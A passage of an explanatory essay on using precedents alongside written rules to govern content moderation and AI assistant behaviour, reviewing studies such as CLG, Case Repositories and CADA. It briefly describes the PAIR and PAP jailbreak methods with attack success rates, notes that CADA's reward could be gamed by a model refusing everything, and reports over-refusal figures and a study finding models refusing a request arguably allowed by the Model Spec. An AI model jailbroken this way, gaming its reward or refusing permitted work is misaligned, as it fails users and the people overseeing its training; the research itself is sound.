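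Another would show the model all 15 retrieved cases at once and let it decide freely. This would test whether binding precedents help a model as they helped most groups of people. Chen and Zhang say they could not fit all the precedents into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. This is puzzling because GPT-4 Turbo could process about 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a 300-page book, and the 2023 prompt had already included a whole list of cases for an older model. A combined prompt does have drawbacks. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) note from earlier research that a model's answer can be affected by the order of the examples and by which label is most common among them. Asking about each case separately avoids the problem of order.

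Comparing CLG with a classifier trained on the archive would show whether the task needs a large language model. In the intermediate draft, Chen and Zhang acknowledge that machine learning tends to beat systems built by experts when data is fairly plentiful. CLG has an advantage when norms change, because a new decision can serve as a precedent immediately, whereas a classifier needs retraining. But a simple vote among past cases has that advantage too. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system in which every past case that is similar enough to the new one casts a vote, and no language model is used after retrieval. Changing the policy means relabeling past cases.

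### Later tests with newer models

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that precedents had no clear advantage over a detailed written policy. They used 4,000 posts from the social media platform Bluesky to test models that can process both text and images. Some prompts contained Bluesky's policy, in varying detail. Others contained past decisions by Bluesky's moderation service, with ten examples of each type of violation and ten harmless posts.

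They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful posts that the model flags) and has a maximum of 1. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best set of examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and 0.42, and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 0.52 and 0.47. Only 2.7% of these posts were harmful, or about 27, so the small differences mean little. Even so, none of the models gained nearly as much from examples as GPT-4 Turbo did from CLG.

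One reason may be that the examples and the answers came from different sources. Majumdar and colleagues labelled the posts themselves but took the examples from Bluesky, and they judged about 16% of the posts that Bluesky had flagged to be safe. Precedents therefore lacked the advantage they had in CLG, where both came from the same group. The written policy was also more detailed than many forum guidelines. Adding specific enforcement rules improved F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. Better rules might also narrow CLG's lead.

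The models did best with fixed examples that were typical of each violation. When Majumdar and colleagues instead retrieved the past violations most similar to each new post, performance fell sharply because the models flagged too many posts, especially as rude. This does not show that retrieval, the first step of CLG, would fail in the same way, because CLG retrieves both kept and removed comments. In this test, every example except the ten harmless posts was a violation, so a harmless new post came with dozens of similar posts that had broken the rules and few, if any, that had not.

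Gemma 4 also ran about 6.5 times slower with the typical examples than with the full policy, and labelling costs were 2.7 times higher for Gemini 3.5 and 32 times higher for GPT-5.6. Many of the examples contained images, so text-only precedents would cost less.

Mazzoni and Failla compared rules alone with the same rules plus precedents, a comparison missing from the CLG experiments. They tested two "System One Models", Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text but return a choice, a probability or a score instead of a written answer. The models had to identify which rule, if any, a post broke. The material included Reddit comments and sentences labelled under Facebook's hate-speech policy. To test precedents, Mazzoni and Failla added the five most similar past cases and kept the list of rules and possible answers the same.

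Precedents generally helped Jev choose the correct rule, which suggests that past decisions contain useful information even for a model that already has the full rules. Jev was free to depart from the precedents, so they can help a model without being binding.

Laya benefited less consistently from precedents, which often changed how frequently it found violations without making it better at telling them from acceptable posts. A similar shift could also explain some of CLG's gains in moderation. If GPT-4 Turbo removed too many comments when it followed rules, precedents could have raised its accuracy just by making it more lenient. Separate error rates for kept and removed comments would help show whether it also got better at telling them apart.

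## Could precedents govern how AI assistants behave?

AI assistants also face questions that depend on social norms, such as how much legal advice to give someone who can't afford a lawyer. Companies usually guide such decisions with written principles. In their December 2024 manuscript, Chen and Zhang suggest that an assistant could use retrieved past cases along with its constitution when it answers a user. The constitution would set out general values, and the cases would show how people had applied those values to similar requests.

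In Chen and Zhang's experiments, people and models judged existing posts and comments. Nobody asked a model to answer a user, so the experiments did not test whether precedents could govern how AI assistants behave. The published version of the paper mentions AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, only as an area that needs more case-based approaches.

CLG would also need some changes. It counts past decisions, which works when the only choices are "keep" and "remove", but past answers to a medical question cannot be counted this way. An assistant would need a short list of response types, such as refusing, giving general information or answering in detail. CLG could then choose the type by counting precedents, but the model would still have to write the answer, and the count could not ensure that the answer was accurate or tactful. Asking the model about each precedent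 separately would also require more computation for every reply.

### Do models interpret a constitution differently?

The case for adding precedents depends on the assumption that written principles leave models too much room for interpretation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. (The lead researcher is Jifan Zhang, not the Amy Zhang who co-developed CLG.) They gave the full document to three models from different companies and asked whether each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%.

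On average, two of these models agreed about 72% of the time, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, which indicates only moderate agreement. In one scenario, a parent wants a homeschool science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, and the assistant provides one. o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. Under the Model Spec, responses should be factually accurate, but the spec does not settle whether an omission violates this requirement. A decision on a similar request could settle it. However, Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to force a choice between two values, so models would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations.

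*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found disagreement about Anthropic's principles too. The researchers turned 56 principles from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models into separate rules, then asked five open-weight models whether real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

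Unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard, though. If each model independently gave the usual answer 87% of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the conversations (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The rules were also single sentences from a list that Anthropic published in 2023. A longer document that explains its principles may leave less room for disagreement.

A constitution can also contain cases. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec includes worked examples, and in one of them the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. Zhang and colleagues use this example like a legal precedent. All the OpenAI models they tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues argue contradicts the tobacco example because both requests concern a public health debate. But a critic could reply that a tobacco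 company's business plan need not contain anything false, whereas the essay would defend a claim that the medical evidence contradicts. The example doesn't settle the vaccine request unless people agree on why the tobacco request was acceptable.

CLG would not remove that difficulty, though retrieval could find closer matches than the Model Spec's fixed examples.

### Longer rules as an alternative

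Ambiguity in written rules is a weaker argument for precedents if better drafting can remove it. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Cisco researchers Berlin and Swanda (2026) removed much of it by writing far longer definitions. Their definition of harassment is over 300 lines long and includes decision steps, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. When models disagree about how to label a conversation, an AI system looks for the passage in the definition that caused the disagreement and drafts a correction for a person to review.

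Berlin and Swanda tested the definitions on real ChatGPT conversations. With paragraph-long definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the models and the category. With the full definitions, pairs of the more capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 of every 1,000, and the largest reduction was 57-fold. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, still disagreed with the others far more often.

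People struggled with the same documents. On a separate set of test conversations, three human annotators disagreed about non-violent crime in 301 of every 1,000 cases, while three leading models disagreed in 84. Chen and Zhang's worry that detailed rules become too long to use therefore applies more to people than to recent models. GPT-4 Turbo's trouble with the long rules of r/Games is weak evidence of what current models can handle.

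He and colleagues also made models more consistent, both by rewriting ambiguous rules and by instructing them to interpret rules in a particular way, such as narrowly or broadly. The instructions helped much more with some rules than with others.

These results weaken the argument for precedents but do not refute it. Berlin and Swanda's models labelled conversations rather than answering them. Cisco could also choose what its categories meant, whereas CLG is meant to follow norms that a community may never have written down. Berlin and Swanda relied on cases too, since their definitions improved as people resolved disputed examples.

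### Building a collection of precedents

A forum that adopts CLG can start with its past moderation decisions, but a company writing a new policy on legal advice has no such archive. It may have records of users' conversations, but those are private and do not show which answers people would consider appropriate. In the moderation experiments, Chen and Zhang removed identifying information from posts, but some participants were still uneasy about seeing other people's full texts. Chen and Zhang suggest that language models could rewrite cases to leave out private or irrelevant details, though a rewrite might also lose the detail that explains a decision.

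*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from Chen and Zhang's research group, proposes a way to create precedents before they are needed by combining expert knowledge, language models and public judgment. The group tried part of the process on legal advice, with a grant from OpenAI.

They started with 33 "seed" questions, many from the Reddit community r/legaladvice. One came from the owner of a free mobile game with millions of players across the United States. The company sells user data, shows advertisements and charges for in-game extras, and the owner asked what its legal strategy should be.

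In August 2023, 20 legal experts discussed the seed questions in six online workshops. They considered five types of response: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer with relevant facts, and a follow-up question. They also identified the features of each question that affected which responses were appropriate. For the mobile game question, the features were where the company operates, whether children play, what data it collects, what is in its terms of service, and whether its advertisers also collect data.

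GPT-4 then rewrote the question to vary one feature at a time. For the advertisers' data collection, it wrote three versions, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect data but do not share it with the company, or collect data and share it with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public would then rate how appropriate each type of response is to each version, and how likely it is to harm them or other people who ask the same question. They could also correct any details that made no sense.

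Feng and colleagues report no public ratings, so the mobile game question never became a usable precedent. They also hadn't decided how many ratings would be enough. The trial shows that experts can name relevant features and that GPT-4 can vary them, but not that the resulting collection would improve an assistant's answers. Public ratings may also be a weak guide for legal questions, because an answer that gets the law wrong can seem helpful and harmless to someone who doesn't notice the error.

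The three versions could still provide evidence about the reason for a decision, which CLG's precedents lack. If people approve of specific advice when advertisers collect nothing but prefer a referral to a lawyer when advertisers share data, the data sharing is the likely reason for the difference. However, GPT-4 also changed some of the wording between versions, which could affect people's preferences too. Retrieval would also be difficult, because the versions are so alike that a search based on textual similarity might return all three for a new question about a mobile game. The judge would then have to notice which one matched on data sharing.

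Covering enough situations would take a lot of work. If each of the 33 questions had five features with three versions of each, changing one feature at a time would produce 495 cases. With five responses to each case, people would have to rate 2,475 responses. Covering every combination of features would require 3⁵ = 243 versions of each question, or more than 8,000 cases and 40,000 responses, for legal advice alone. The choice of cases therefore matters, and in 2023 Chen and Zhang recommended a set that covers a wide range, with cases that are clear enough to judge and provoke some disagreement.

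### Training models to reason from cases

Another approach is to train a model on cases so it does not need to retrieve them later. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a version called Case-Augmented Deliberative Alignment (CADA) in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. CADA builds on deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer.

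Jin and colleagues first compared detailed rules with brief rules illustrated by cases. They had a model write its reasoning and an answer for each of 500 harmful requests, using one kind of guidance or the other. They then fine-tuned two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Deepthought-8B, on the results.

CADA adds reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different responses and training makes those that earn higher rewards more likely. Jin and colleagues again used 500 harmful requests, giving a reward of −1 for complying, 0 for refusing without reasoning and 1 for refusing with reasoning. A penalty limited how far the model moved from its original behaviour.

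They tested the models with two kinds of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer a harmful request. In PAIR, another language model keeps revising the request until the attack succeeds. PAP uses persuasion, in this case misrepresentation. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, PAIR | Llama 3 8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
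|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Detailed rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Brief rules and cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |
| CADA | 20.4 | 8.1 | 76.2 | 23.0 |

Training with cases protected models better than training with detailed rules in all four comparisons, though the difference was small for Deepthought-8B under PAIR. It also left the models more willing to answer harmless requests. But Jin and colleagues added cases and shortened the rules at the same time. They suspect that long rules make models focus too much on the listed dangers, so the shorter rules could account for some of the benefit. Training a model on the brief rules without cases would separate the two effects.

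CADA did best in every column and slightly reduced over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, Llama 3 8B answered 89.1% of the harmless requests after CADA, up from 88.0%, and Deepthought-8B answered 91.2%, up from 88.8%. Fine-tuning on the case-based answers without reinforcement learning lowered the figures to 85.2% and 86.6%. The gain for Llama 3 8B amounts to only about three of the test's 250 harmless prompts.

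Jin and colleagues compared CADA only with the original models and with other training methods that also used cases, so these figures do not show that cases made CADA better than a similar method based on rules. The reward also did not check whether a case supported the refusal. Because every training request was harmful, a model could earn the full reward by refusing everything and giving a reason. The main safeguard against this was the penalty for changing the model too much.

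Jin and colleagues also put the guidance in the prompt, without any training. This is closer to Chen and Zhang's proposal, because the model consults cases as it answers. Cases again did better than detailed rules, but both left Llama 3 8B more vulnerable to attack than it was without guidance. The PAIR attack succeeded 44% of the time without guidance, 78% with detailed rules and 72% with cases. Both kinds of guidance helped Deepthought-8B, which is built to reason before answering. PAIR's success rate against it fell from 84% to 56% with rules and 48% with cases. Adding cases to a prompt may therefore help only if the model can reason well about them.

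Even if CADA works as intended, its decisions are harder to challenge than CLG's. CADA uses cases to train the model, and the model's later answers cite no precedent. A user who objects to a refusal therefore cannot find the case behind it, and the company cannot correct the problem by changing one past decision. Jin and colleagues' cases are also teaching examples rather than a community's recorded decisions, and the model's answer does not depend on a vote among them.

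### Principles and analogies

Legal theory offers a reason to combine rules and cases. Caputo compares AI constitutions with Ronald Dworkin's legal philosophy, and case-based methods with Cass Sunstein's account of analogy. Dworkin thought judges should look for the principles that best explain and justify the law as a whole. Sunstein emphasises reasoning from one case to another, which lets people agree on a result without agreeing on a deeper theory. For example, people might agree that an assistant should not help a stalker find someone's address, even if some are concerned about privacy and others about danger.

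Caputo cites a case that Dworkin used to show why precedents may not be enough. A mother suffered nervous shock after seeing her injured family in hospital, and earlier courts had compensated people who suffered shock at the scene of an accident. Those decisions fit both a rule limited to the scene and a broader rule covering any shock a careless driver could foresee. A judge needs some principle to choose between the rules, and CLG does not require one. Caputo's objection to *Case Repositories*, that experts choose which features matter, therefore concerns the principle behind that choice as well as who makes it.

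Principles are harder to interpret without cases. According to Caputo, a legal rule becomes clearer as courts apply it to varied situations and give reasons that later judges can use. He and his colleagues note that AI constitutions also lack anything like legislative history, the record of debate that can help a court interpret a law. A collection of reasoned decisions could help with both problems if each entry identified the principle involved and explained why it led to that result. Neither CLG nor *Case Repositories* requires this.

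Rules would still be useful to people. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that short, general rules are easier for newcomers to learn from and for communities to debate, while each precedent covers only a small part of what a policy must address. Someone who wants to know what an assistant will refuse to do would rather read a page of rules than search thousands of cases. Chen and Zhang propose using cases to improve the rules. A community could find situations where its rules are unclear, write test cases about them and vote on the answers. The results could serve as precedents or show where the rules need revision.

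### Conflicting and outdated precedents

CLG settles a conflict between precedents by counting them, but Chen and Zhang recognise that a conflict may mean the existing cases are not enough. If the community needs a new criterion, they suggest asking a digital jury, a panel of members who vote on the case. If people disagree about how to apply the old cases, deliberation may help more. Either way, the result could guide later decisions. But an assistant could not keep a user waiting for a jury, so it would need a provisional answer, perhaps based on its constitution. The jury's decision would mostly benefit people who ask later.

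More human review would also expose more people to disturbing material. Chen and Zhang warn that moderators who read past cases may see more harmful content than those who read rules. Having a language model select the precedents would reduce this exposure, but people would still have to decide the original cases and hear appeals.

Precedents can become outdated even when they do not conflict, because a community's values or the law that an assistant describes may change. Chen and Zhang propose "retiring" stale, rarely cited precedents and letting judges flag decisions they disagree with so that the community can overturn them. If the system also recorded which decisions relied on which precedents, overturning a precedent could trigger a review of the decisions that relied on it.

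Citation counts don't reliably show whether a precedent is still sound. A decision about a rare medical emergency may remain important even if nobody has cited it for years. An answer about data privacy could remain popular after a change in the law has made it wrong, and each new citation would make it look more current. A judge could flag such errors, but only after noticing them, and a language model that selects precedents may not know that the law has changed. People would therefore need to check the precedents in a repository for legal advice whenever the relevant law changes.
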